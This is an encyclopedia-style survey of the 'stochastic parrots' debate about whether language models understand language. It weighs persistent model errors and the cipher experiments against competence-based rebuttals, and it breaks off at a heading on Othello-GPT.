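# Persistent language model errors and the stochastic parrots view

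## The stochastic parrots claim and the errors cited for it

The term "stochastic parrot" describes a language model as a system that strings words together according to how often they occur together, without reference to what they mean. Bender, Gebru and colleagues coined it in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) for the large language models of the time, the predecessors of those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and "parrot" refers to copying speech without understanding it.

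Critics soon took the phrase beyond the paper and used it as a general verdict on language models. As proof, they pointed to mistakes that an equally fluent person would rarely make, such as citing books that don't exist or miscounting the letters in a common word. Others replied that the mistakes have different causes, or that newer models no longer make them. Both positions depend on details of how developers build these models.

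### How a language model produces text

Software first splits text into tokens, which are often whole words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number. "The" is a single token, while "strawberry" may become two or three. The model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes the tokens so far as input and estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

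Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". A model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.70, "Sydney" 0.20 and "a" 0.04, and spread the remaining 0.06 over tens of thousands of other tokens (these figures are invented). The surrounding program then picks a token. It can always take the most likely one, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case it picks "Sydney" about one time in five. The program adds the token to the text, the model computes new probabilities for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the program picks a token that marks the end. Once "Sydney" is in the text, all later probabilities depend on it, and the model may go on to produce a fluent sentence about the parliament buildings there. The same steps produce true and false sentences, and none of those steps involves checking a reference source.

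The probabilities come from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *ChatGP-why*, a set of lecture slides (Bender, 2023), explains that training compares the network's prediction with the word that actually came next and, where they differ, adjusts the weights slightly. The usual measure of the difference is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual token. If the next word in the training text is "Canberra", the penalty in the example is −ln 0.70, about 0.36. If a careless web page has "Sydney" instead, the penalty is −ln 0.20, about 1.61, and the adjustment raises the probability of "Sydney". Over trillions of tokens, the probabilities come to follow what people have written, which includes a great deal of truth and a fair number of popular mistakes, with no labels to distinguish them.

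A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so when given an exam question, it may well produce another exam question instead of an answer. Developers therefore add post-training. They train the model to imitate good answers written by people, then ask raters to choose between pairs of its answers and adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more probable. Post-training also affects how often a model abstains by outputting "I don't know" instead of guessing.

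Reasoning training is a newer form of post-training; OpenAI released its first model trained this way, o1, in September 2024. The model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Where a computer can check the result, as with a sum or a program that must pass certain tests, the training makes the sequences of steps that ended in a correct result more probable. The model still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities depend on which sequences ended in correct results as well as on which sequences people wrote.

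### What the 2021 paper claimed

Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru co-led a team on AI ethics at Google. Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. The dispute ended with Gebru's departure in December 2020 and made the paper famous before it was published. Language models had grown from 340 million weights in BERT, a Google model of the late 2010s, to 175 billion in OpenAI's GPT-3 and 1.6 trillion in Google's Switch-C. The paper is about the drawbacks of this growth and whether anyone needed it.

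Bender and colleagues describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities about how the forms combine and "without any reference to meaning". Linguistic form is the observable part of language, the marks on a page or the sounds in the air. They say a model generates text without an intention to communicate, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind. They argue that any coherence in the text comes from the reader, because people habitually make sense of language by guessing what the speaker believes and wants, even when there is no speaker. The paper's example is a GPT-3 answer about the Wagner group, the Russian mercenary company, that reads like a briefing on its commander's career.

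The three denials are not equally easy to defend. Salvaggio (2026), an artist and writer who went through the passage line by line, largely accepts that the text lacks intention. He finds the denial about the reader the hardest to accept, because an industry now tunes the output to an imagined reader. The errors bear most directly on the denial of any model of the world. One would expect false references and wrong sums from a system with no model of the world, but also from one with a poor or patchy model.

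The claim builds on an earlier argument by Bender and Koller (2020) in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke. They argue that a system trained only on expressions cannot learn this relation, however much text it gets, because it sees only one side of it. They illustrate this with an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islanders. The octopus learns the statistics of their messages well enough to pass for one of them in small talk, but it has no useful reply when the other begs for help against a bear, because it has never connected words with things.

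Bender and Koller limit their claim to systems trained *only* to predict strings of text. They allow that other kinds of training data may carry some meaning. For example, they accept that a learner that could interpret the unit tests in a body of computer code, which pair inputs with expected outputs, would have partial grounding, meaning a partial link from form to something outside it. Reasoning training on code now relies on tests of this sort. The 2021 definition is looser because it covers systems "trained on string prediction tasks", without the word "only", so a chatbot of 2026 could fall under that definition but not under the earlier one.

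Writers disagree about whether the phrase applies to newer systems. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), an online magazine article, holds that the phrase described pretrained models from a time when further training was just beginning, and that those models were nothing like today's. Salvaggio gives later additions less weight, arguing that a chatbot is more useful if it can look up whether a train has left, but that the model still receives the train's whereabouts as text and responds with more text. *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot* (Mitchell, 2026), written by a co-author of the 2021 paper, keeps the phrase for language models as distinct from the larger AI systems built around them. The wording of the 2020 argument alone does not settle whether it applies to a model with extensive post-training. Anyone who applies it to such a model has to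 show that the later training adds nothing of the relevant kind.

Most of the 2021 paper makes arguments that don't depend on the parrot claim, because a model that understood every word would use the same electricity and learn from the same skewed data. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that a single training procedure, including an automated search for the best network design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for the average person. They object that the people most exposed to climate change seldom speak the languages the models are built for. They also criticize bias in the training data. The text used to train GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, came from web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to, and a survey had found that two thirds of Reddit's American users were men.

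Accountability is more closely related to the parrot claim. The paper recalls a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. The software produced a fluent sentence, but nobody was accountable for its truth, and Bender and colleagues hold that such accountability is part of what fixes the meaning of words. The complaint would still hold if models were proven to understand language. Bender later objected when people said the paper's "predictions" had come true, because they were warnings.

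### The four kinds of error

The 2021 paper predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Its evidence of failure came from more technical studies, in which researchers altered standard tests of language understanding to remove accidental clues and the models' scores fell sharply. In one such study, which Bender and Koller also discuss, BERT judged arguments remarkably well until the experimenters added negated versions of the same items. It then did no better than chance.

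Once millions of people were using chatbots, everyday mistakes took over as the evidence cited for the stochastic parrots claim. *Why we need to be careful with LLMs in medicine* (2024), an article in *Frontiers in Medicine*, makes the common argument that the models predict the next word from statistical correlations, without understanding, and so can produce information that sounds plausible but is wrong. Such output is usually called hallucination. Four kinds of error recur in the debate, and critics draw a somewhat different lesson from each.

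**Invented citations.** In 2023 lawyers in New York filed a brief that relied on *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a court decision that ChatGPT had made up, including its volume and page number. A fabricated citation like this differs from a real work cited wrongly. Citations have a rigid form that is easy to imitate, and to a critic, the model appears to have reproduced that form without understanding its meaning.

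Language models sometimes recall a fact in only one direction, an error researchers call the reversal curse. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as the mother of the actor Tom Cruise, but it often failed when asked who her son is. Anyone who understands what a mother is can reverse the fact, so the failure suggests that the model had stored a sequence of words rather than a relation between two people.

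**Mistakes in counting letters and in arithmetic.** In 2024, chatbots often said that the letter r occurs twice in "strawberry". It occurs three times, and a child who can spell the word can count them. Chatbots made similar mistakes in long multiplication, and Bender and Koller had already judged that a pure language model could not do even simple sums. These errors raise the suspicion that the model produces something resembling an answer without carrying out a procedure to find one.

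Critics cite cases in which a model's answer changes when a question is reworded. One school problem asks how many kiwis a boy picked over three days and mentions that five of them were smaller than average. Some 2024 models subtracted the five, although the size of the fruit doesn't affect the count. In school problems, a number in that position usually has to be used in the calculation, so critics conclude that the models were responding to the wording.

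### Where the sides part

Nobody in this debate denies that the errors happened, but people disagree about their cause. A language model produces all its output by predicting tokens, including correct answers, so attributing a mistake to prediction in general explains little. To support the stochastic parrots claim, a critic has to show that the mistake follows from learning form without meaning and would not be expected otherwise. Other explanations are often mundane. For example, a model may miscount the letters in "strawberry" because it receives the word in two or three pieces rather than letter by letter, or give a wrong answer because its training rewarded guessing.

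Later models may not make the same errors. Nearly all the examples above come from models that their developers have since replaced, and a GPT-4 failure in 2023 is weak evidence about a model of late 2026 until someone repeats the test. Even when an error disappears, the underlying weakness may remain. A developer can fix the strawberry mistake by adding that question to the training data, and can hide weak arithmetic by sending sums to a calculator. If the fix were general, the model would also succeed on words and numbers that were not in its training data, without outside tools.

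The hardest disagreement is over whether the disappearance of an error would count against the claim at all. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the critique is refuted on some readings and still valid on others, and attributes the confusion to the lack of a clear definition. If the claim is about how a model produces text and what it lacks when doing so, a model could in principle give perfect answers and still be a parrot. Bender and Koller, however, wrote that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test because it cannot connect its utterances to the world, so observation can support or contradict their argument.

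## The case that the errors show mere text prediction

Critics use the errors in two ways, and the same writer often does both. Sometimes they treat an error as evidence that the system is always just predicting text, because a system that understood what it was writing about would not have made the mistake. At other times they argue from how a language model works and use an error only as an illustration. Better models weaken the first argument but not the second.

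### Errors as evidence

In *Why DO large language models hallucinate*, a newsletter post from May 2025, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticized neural networks for decades, bases the argument on errors in a short biography. The American comic actor Harry Shearer had sent him a biography of himself from AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. It correctly linked Shearer to *The Simpsons* and the film *This Is Spinal Tap*, but it wrongly described him as British, gave his Spinal Tap character an invented name and connected him with *Jaws*. Checking Shearer's Wikipedia page would have caught most of these errors in seconds.

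Marcus compares the process to Mad Libs, the party game in which players fill in the blanks in a story. A biography has the form "this person is a [nationality] [profession] known for [work]", and the model fills each blank with words that often occur near the words already there. Shearer's name occurs with Spinal Tap so often that the model gets his work right, but words for actors, comedians and musicians often occur near "British", so it gets his nationality wrong. Marcus explains fabricated citations and wrong figures in financial reports the same way. For a citation, the model has learned what a reference looks like and fills in a title, a journal and page numbers that fit, without checking them against any list of real works.

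As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A writer who understood what a biography or a reference is for would know that its details have to match something outside the text, and could check them.
2. Language models routinely produce biographies, references and reports with the right form and wrong details, even when the right details are easy to find.
3. So language models do not understand these texts as such a writer does.
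4. A system that had learned only which words tend to occur together would produce just this mixture of reliable form and unreliable detail.
5. So that is probably all a language model has learned, and its correct details come from the same source as its wrong ones.

The argument depends most on its last step, which draws a conclusion about the right answers from the wrong ones. This step is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how weak the competing explanations are. Marcus's best evidence for it is a study in which models answered 60 questions about CNN articles that the testers included with the questions. Between 15% and 60% of the answers, depending on the model, contained hallucinations. A gap in the model's stored knowledge can't explain those mistakes, since the facts were in the prompt.

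The opening premise is weaker than it looks. Marcus himself says that people check facts only "sometimes, when well motivated", and anyone who writes a biography from memory will get some of it wrong. The argument needs a premise about the *kind* of error, namely that people forget a character's name but seldom supply a fluent replacement without noticing. Marcus also writes only that language models "on their own" may never check facts reliably, which leaves open the possibility that a system pairing a model with a search engine or a database could.

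Marcus attributes the errors to the lack of a world model, an internal representation of things and how they relate that a system can consult and update. His other example is chess. The models he was writing about could not reliably stick to legal moves, even though their training data included the rules and millions of games. He concludes that they pick up statistical tendencies without fully arriving at the abstractions behind them.

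This is part of a wider claim that neural networks generalize poorly beyond their training data. Marcus was already making that claim in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. One of his demonstrations used a small network that learned to copy binary numbers. All the training examples were even, so they all ended in 0. Given 1111, the network output 1110. Most people would have inferred the rule "copy the input", but the network had learned that the last digit is always 0.

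A large language model is much harder to test in this way because its training data covers so much that a tester can rarely be sure a question lies outside it. If the model succeeds, the critic can say it had seen something similar, and if it fails, a defender can blame something other than unfamiliarity. Testing the claim requires a measure of how familiar a question is, which examples like the Shearer biography don't provide.

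### Errors as illustration

In a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, Bender said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". She compared asking a chatbot a question to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives a random stock answer whatever it is asked.

The claim that language models are right only "by chance" is plainly wrong about accuracy, since they can pass a bar exam and random answers can't. It makes more sense as a claim about causes, meaning that the same process produces true and false sentences and truth plays no part in it. On that reading, an invented reference is produced in the same way as a correct one, but its falsity lets the reader see that the process doesn't depend on truth. Even so, "by chance" is a poor description of reasoning training, which favors steps *because* they led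 to correct results. Bender could reply that the checking program supplied the truth and the model supplied only text, but that is a claim about understanding rather than chance.

Salvaggio defines stochastic parrots as systems that produce fluent text "with no informed intention" and without accountability. Accuracy isn't part of this definition, so no benchmark score bears on whether a system meets it. He applies the definition to the 2021 paper's statement that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This is one of the paper's more vulnerable sentences, because the web consists largely of people doing exactly that. Salvaggio grants this, but he thinks the data contains only the form of those exchanges, not the intent behind them. He compares this to a dog that can go to church but can't be Catholic.

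Salvaggio (2026), in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, extends the stochastic parrot idea to agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps. He calls them a "stochastic flock", parrots stacked so that each one's output feeds the others. He accepts that agents can write code to solve a problem and keep rewriting it until it works, but maintains that the parrot description still holds, because nothing in the flock can be held accountable and an error can pass through many steps before anyone notices it.

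The article was a reply to the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans, who had argued that treating AI as autocomplete was perhaps defensible in 2023 but no longer is. In a later post, *On Flocks*, Salvaggio sums up his answer by saying that expert criticism of language models never depended on their being useless. That is true of the objections to energy use, biased data and hidden labor, but Marcus's argument depends on the models continuing to make errors.

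Bender objected to Salvaggio's concession. She told him she had stopped reading at his first sentence, "AI technology is advancing", and later asked how he was measuring the advance. She also asked what he thought the models could do that she and her co-authors had denied in 2021. He answered that they generate text, code or images that are sometimes what the user asked for. So people can agree that better output would not refute the description and still disagree about how much the output has improved.

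Two of the 2021 authors restated their position in 2026, and both limited how the phrase "stochastic parrots" should be used. In her post, Margaret Mitchell applies it only to language models. If a chatbot stops inventing references because it now searches a library catalogue before answering, the improvement comes from the larger system, and the model inside it may be as much of a parrot as before. This defence of the parrot view does not apply when a model improves without outside tools.

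Bender replied to common misreadings in a post called *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, and discussed the phrase again in a June interview with *IEEE Spectrum*. According to AInauten's summary of the interview, *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”*, she said she meant the phrase to describe large language models that generate synthetic text, not to label all AI or to insult the models. Such a description doesn't imply which tasks a model will fail at.

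Her objection to the word "AI" goes further than Mitchell's. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia-style article, Bender (2026) argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play Go, translate or generate text are separate systems, each built for its purpose. She thinks grouping them under one name creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly. On this view, a success in protein research is no evidence about chatbots. The argument is weaker for language models, since a single model now translates, writes programs and answers exam questions.

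Bender also distrusts the usual evidence of generality. She writes that researchers have accepted the size of a dataset, or the number of different subtasks in a test, as a stand-in for general ability. A critic who agrees will not be persuaded by a rising score alone.

Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, fault both those who revise the critique whenever models improve and those who use the parrot as a quick way to deflate hype. They argue that both groups focus too much on whether the models work, when they should ask "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost". The cost they mean is the thinking that people no longer do for themselves and the displacement of workers, particularly in jobs associated with women. They keep the parrot as a precise account of how the models work, one that shows what people give up when they delegate mental work to the models.

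Much of this doesn't depend on error rates. Whether students should hand their essays to a machine is a question about education, even if the essays are good. But Ray and Guest also describe what the models do as statistical pattern-matching, in contrast to the "iterative, grounded processes that constitute thinking". That is a factual premise, and neither the cost of a technology nor the definition of a word can establish it.

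### What training on prediction should leave behind

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues worked out what pattern of errors training on text prediction should produce, then checked whether GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, showed it. Autoregression means predicting each item in a sequence from the items before it.

The argument borrows an idea from biology: the problem that shaped a system can explain its strengths and weaknesses, even when the system now does something else. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds each year and has to find them again, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which relies much less on buried food. People get back pain partly because the human spine evolved from one suited to walking on four legs. By the same reasoning, a language model's strengths and weaknesses can be explained by its original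 problem, which was predicting the next word of internet text.

From this, McCoy and colleagues derived three predictions. A model should be more accurate on tasks that are common in its training text than on rare tasks of equal complexity. It should also be more accurate when the correct answer is a likely sequence of words and, to a lesser extent, when the input is a likely sequence. These predictions are informative because they cover tasks in which probability ought not to matter, such as sorting a list, which has one right answer and a simple procedure for reaching it.

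The prediction about answers follows from Bayes' rule. Finding the most probable output for a given input means finding the output that maximizes

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well a candidate answer fits the input, and the second measures how likely the answer is as text, whatever the input. In a task with one right answer, the first factor should be zero for every wrong candidate, which would make the second irrelevant. But a trained network's estimates are rarely exactly zero, so the second factor still influences the answer.

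Suppose a coded message ends in "their owl". The model gives the correct word a fit of 0.9 and the near miss "own" a fit of 0.05. After "their", however, "own" might have a probability of 0.2 and "owl" 0.0001. Multiplying fit by probability gives 0.00009 for "owl" and 0.01 for "own", so the wrong word scores more than a hundred times higher. (These figures are invented, but GPT-4 did make this mistake.) McCoy and colleagues use this calculation to work out how a system that solves the prediction problem well would tend to behave, without claiming that a model carries out the multiplication.

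### The cipher experiment

Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". The same procedure undoes all 25 possible shifts, but some are much more common in web text than others. People on online forums use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the natural choice for explaining the idea.

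McCoy and colleagues encoded 100 sentences from a news site with each of the 25 shifts. They told the model which shift they had used, showed it an example and asked for the original sentence. GPT-4 got 82% right with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least 50% with a shift of 13 (rot-13). It got less than 3% right with every other shift, including 2% with a shift of 2. GPT-3.5 got 21% right with rot-13 and 0% with the other shifts.

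Nothing about the task itself explains why a shift of 2 should be so much harder than a shift of either 1 or 3. Frequency explains most of the pattern, but not why GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3 than on rot-13, which was by far the most common shift in the web text that McCoy and colleagues sampled. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's training data may have contained a different mix of documents.

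To test the effect of the answer's probability, they used only rot-13 and varied how likely the sentences were. They replaced words in the news sentences with unlikely ones of the same length, which produced lines such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Then they shuffled the words of those sentences. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. When it had to encode English into rot-13, making the sentence the input, its accuracy fell from 21% on likely sentences to 11% on unlikely ones. The input's probability had no significant effect on GPT-3.5's accuracy.

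The wrong answers were often more natural than the right ones. A sentence about the need to "collaborate with otters" came back as "collaborate with others". With a shift of 10, which GPT-4 could hardly decode, a sentence about a university professor came back as the opening of Hamlet's very familiar "To be or not to be" speech. The formula predicts such errors, because the less a model can get from the cipher, the more its answer depends on how likely the text is in general.

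McCoy and colleagues found the same pattern in various other tasks. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on some of them, including a comparison of two sorting orders that are about equally common.

| Task | Common task or likely answer | Rare task or unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Form an acronym | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical: 80% | Reverse alphabetical: 32% |
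| Multiply and add | × 9/5, + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit): 33% | × 7/5, + 31: 0% |
| Put reversed words back in order | Ordinary sentence: 97% | Unlikely word order: 53% |
| Decode Pig Latin | Ordinary sentence: 83% | Unlikely word order: 28% |
| Sort numbers (comparison) | Ascending: 82% | Descending: 80% |

The number-sorting result rules out the explanation that sorting backwards is harder in itself, because GPT-4 did no worse on descending numbers than on ascending ones. In the web sample, mentions of alphabetical order were about 150 times as common as mentions of reverse alphabetical order, while mentions of descending order were slightly more common than mentions of ascending order. GPT-4's accuracy dropped only for the order that was much rarer than its counterpart.

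The errors might also occur because the models receive tokens instead of letters. To test this, McCoy and colleagues asked both models to spell 1,000 words that are single tokens, and both got more than 99% right. In counting tasks, accuracy correlated more closely with how common the correct number is in web text than with how large it is.

Nothing in GPT-4's answers indicated that they might be wrong. In a small follow-up, McCoy and colleagues asked it to rate the difficulty of 15 questions it had just answered incorrectly, on a scale from 1 to 10. It rated every question 1. This fits Marcus's complaint that the models can't check their own output, although 15 ratings across three kinds of task are weak evidence.

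People show some of these tendencies too. They read likely sentences more easily, and many who hear "The mother gave the candle the daughter" take it to mean that the daughter got the candle. McCoy and colleagues expect people to be much less sensitive to probability in tasks such as decoding a cipher, but they did not test any people. Their experiments show that GPT-4's errors follow the statistics of text, but how far this sets it apart from a person is still conjecture.

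### The retest on a reasoning model

GPT-4 had to answer immediately in most of these tests. When McCoy and colleagues had it write out intermediate steps, it decoded more messages but still did best on common shifts and likely sentences. OpenAI's o1 was a harder test of their theory, because its training rewarded correct reasoning as well as prediction. McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave a preview version of o1 some of the same tasks in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024).

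On second-letter acronyms, GPT-4 had scored 3%, while o1 scored 99.9%, almost the same as its 100% on first-letter ones. It no longer seemed to do better on common tasks than on rare ones. In the cipher task, however, o1 still did better when the answer was a likely sentence. Its accuracy ranged from 92% on the most likely sentences to 47% on the least likely, and that lowest score was close to GPT-4's best.

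A score near 100% can hide a difference in difficulty, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. They gave o1 lists in which every word began with the letter i, so sorting them required comparing later letters. o1 did substantially better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. They also compared rot-13 with the rarer rot-12. o1 did about equally well on both when the sentences were likely, but better on rot-13 when they were less likely.

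They also measured the length of o1's reasoning, using the token counts that OpenAI reported even though it hid the reasoning itself from users. The model used far more tokens on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones, even though it got nearly all of both right. Across the four tasks in which the likelihood of the answer varied, it also tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely.

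McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways the model could still be biased toward likely text. It generates its reasoning token by token, so the bias may affect each step. And if it compares several lines of reasoning, it may favor those whose answers sound more plausible. They propose adding parts that involve no probabilities, such as a program that runs Python code. A few lines of code can shift letters by 12 as reliably as by 13.

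The preview dates from September 2024, and OpenAI has replaced it many times since, so its scores are weak evidence of how strong the effect is in the models of late 2026. Measuring the effect in those models will require harder tasks than these, because a model that gets everything right can't show an effect on accuracy.

The predictions passed a test they could have failed, so they are better evidence than a collection of embarrassing answers. But they support a weaker claim than the parrot claim. McCoy and colleagues say only that some tasks are harder for language models than others, and explicitly not that models can't do the hard ones. They take no position on whether models capture meaning. Their 2023 analysis also left out post-training because they guessed that pretraining, which is much longer, does more to shape a model. o1's results show how much post-training can change.

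The figures are even evidence against calling this "mere" text prediction. A system that only produced likely text would almost never output a shuffled sentence such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?", yet GPT-4 decoded 13% of these sentences correctly. To do so, it had to follow the cipher even when nearly everything it had learned about which word comes next favored a different word.

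## The case that the errors have other explanations

Defenders of language models mostly accept that the errors happened but dispute what follows from them. Some trace each error to a particular quirk in how developers build or test the models. Others reply that failing a test doesn't necessarily mean a model lacks the ability, that people make systematic errors too, or that the parrot description leaves out what researchers have found inside the models.

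### A separate cause for each error

Each of the four errors has a fairly mundane candidate explanation:

- A model invents citations partly because its training and tests reward a guess more than an admission of ignorance.
- It recalls some facts in only one direction because training on "A is B" makes B more likely after A without making A more likely after B.
- It miscounts letters because it receives tokens, and it gets long sums wrong when it has to answer without writing out the steps.
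- It changes its answer to a reworded question because wording usually carries information in its training text.

On this account, the errors are weak evidence about understanding in general. A person who saw each word as a numbered block would miscount the letters too, even if she knew exactly what the words meant. The errors also need different fixes, such as new grading rules for one and a different way of splitting text for another, which would be surprising if all four came from a single lack of understanding.

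A critic can answer that some of these explanations restate the parrot claim in technical language. For example, anyone who says that training on "A is B" raised the probability of B after A, but not of A after B, concedes that the model learned a sequence. Tokenization is more independent of the parrot claim, but McCoy and colleagues' spelling and counting tests suggest that it doesn't fully explain the errors. The case for other explanations is strongest for invented citations, since a student who understands a subject will also guess when a wrong answer carries no penalty.

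### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge behind an ability, from performance, what someone does with it on a given occasion. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". But if the same speaker can't follow a conversation in Mandarin because they never learned the language, they lack the knowledge itself.

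Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply the distinction between performance and competence to machines, as psychologists already do to infants. Babies drop their favorite toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But when experimenters showed them puppet shows in which some objects floated without support, they stared longer at the floating ones. They had expected the objects to fall, and had dropped their toys because they had poor control of their hands. Firestone calls a test "species-fair" if it allows for such obstacles.

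Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, extend the argument to language models. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, to avoid assuming that a model "knows" anything. They complain that researchers distinguish performance from competence only when a model does well. In that case researchers ask whether the success came from a shortcut, such as having seen the answers in training, but they tend to treat a failure as evidence that the model lacks the competence.

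One example involves sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", despite the nouns in between. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people handled hard cases of this kind better than language models did. However, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. Andrew Lampinen repeated the test with a few worked examples in the prompt. The models then did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. A few sentences provide very little training in English grammar, so the examples probably didn't teach the models the skill, though a sceptic could say they did.

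The required form of an answer can also hide an ability. Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences, without asking a question. The second method often gave better results, because judging a sentence explicitly takes a skill beyond tracking its grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports a similar case with a false-belief test, which checks whether someone can keep track of another person's mistaken belief. A pretrained model that couldn't answer in the required format could still show the ability in the probabilities it gave to the possible answers.

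A model may also make errors because it is allowed too little computation before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing as many times as the tester allows. In one test, someone put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to fill in what that was. With the same weights, it favored "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

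But a generous enough defender can use such explanations to excuse any failure. A dispute over analogies shows how hard it can be to tell a fair explanation from an excuse. Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (not the Margaret Mitchell of the 2021 paper) then reordered the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models couldn't do reliably without running code. Their explanation can be tested, because if a counting tool restores the scores, counting was the obstacle. But it doesn't help defend a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry", since counting is the ability being tested there.

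Applying the distinction can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that may be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone gives a comparable case from the image-recognition networks of the time, which struggled to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. He could find no unfair feature of the test that would explain the difference.

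Good results need the same scrutiny as bad ones. In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, Melanie Mitchell recalls a system that identified skin cancers in photographs partly by the presence of a ruler, which was more common in pictures of malignant tumors. Millière and Rathkopf agree that successes and failures are both evidence, and that later tests can overturn either.

### The comparison with human error

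People who plainly understand English get lost in sentences with several nested clauses because they run out of working memory. If systematic errors proved a lack of understanding, they would prove it of people too, so a critic who counts such errors against models but not people needs a reason. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises the question of whether it is always right to discount errors like these when judging people but not when judging models.

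Some errors that look alien depend on the situation in which the system has to answer. Image classifiers had confidently labeled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, for example calling a pattern of black, white and gray bars a crossword puzzle. Zhou and Firestone showed people such patterns and made them choose from labels available to the machine. The people picked the machine's label more often than chance. The classifier could not answer "none of these". Similarly, a chatbot is less likely to abstain if its training favors a confident answer.

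People make systematic errors about things they understand, so a model's systematic errors don't prove that it understands nothing. This doesn't show that the two kinds of error are alike. People often slip because of limits on memory and attention, and they can often correct themselves with more time or a pencil. A speaker who says "swimmed" usually hears the mistake, but GPT-4's answers in McCoy and colleagues' tests showed no sign that it had detected its own. Language models have also invented whole court decisions. A hurried lawyer may get the date of a case wrong but will seldom invent a decision without realizing it.

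The background evidence also differs. We excuse a speaker's slip of the tongue because everything else she says and does shows that she knows the language. With a language model, fluent text is most of what we have to go on, and it is disputed whether fluent text indicates understanding. Defenders therefore need another kind of evidence, which they look for in how the models were trained and what happens inside them.

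### Prediction as a stage of training

The journalist Kelsey Piper, writing in The Argument, objects that "next-token predictor" describes pretraining and ignores everything that comes after it. She typed "who was the president in 1880" into the pretrained version of GPT-2, and it continued in the style of a history book, with an invented story about a president who resigned under fire. When she added a request to answer in iambic pentameter, it produced a passage about the letters of a Mrs. Taylor. A current chatbot treats the same words as an instruction and at least attempts the verse. It will also write surprising, improbable sentences on request. Piper concludes that prediction is an ability such a model can use, even to choose unlikely words, rather than a description of what it is.

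Her comparison is uneven because GPT-2 is a small model from 2019. She admits that it is a very weak predictor, so its answers reflect its size as well as its lack of further training. One reader replied that every language model predicts tokens at every stage, that later training only shifts the probabilities, and that nearly all the information comes from pretraining. The reader is right about the mechanism, but post-training rewards some answers over others, so the shifted probabilities are no longer a forecast of any existing text.

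In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the reader's objection confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction. Many neuroscientists also believe that the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input, but nobody concludes that people merely predict.

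Alexander's argument shows that training on prediction could produce something like thought, but not that it has. A critic will point out that a child predicts sensations that come from tigers and teachers, whereas a text model predicts tokens that come from what people wrote about them. Bender and Koller's octopus example was meant to illustrate this difference, and the analogy with evolution does not remove it.

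### Othello-GPT

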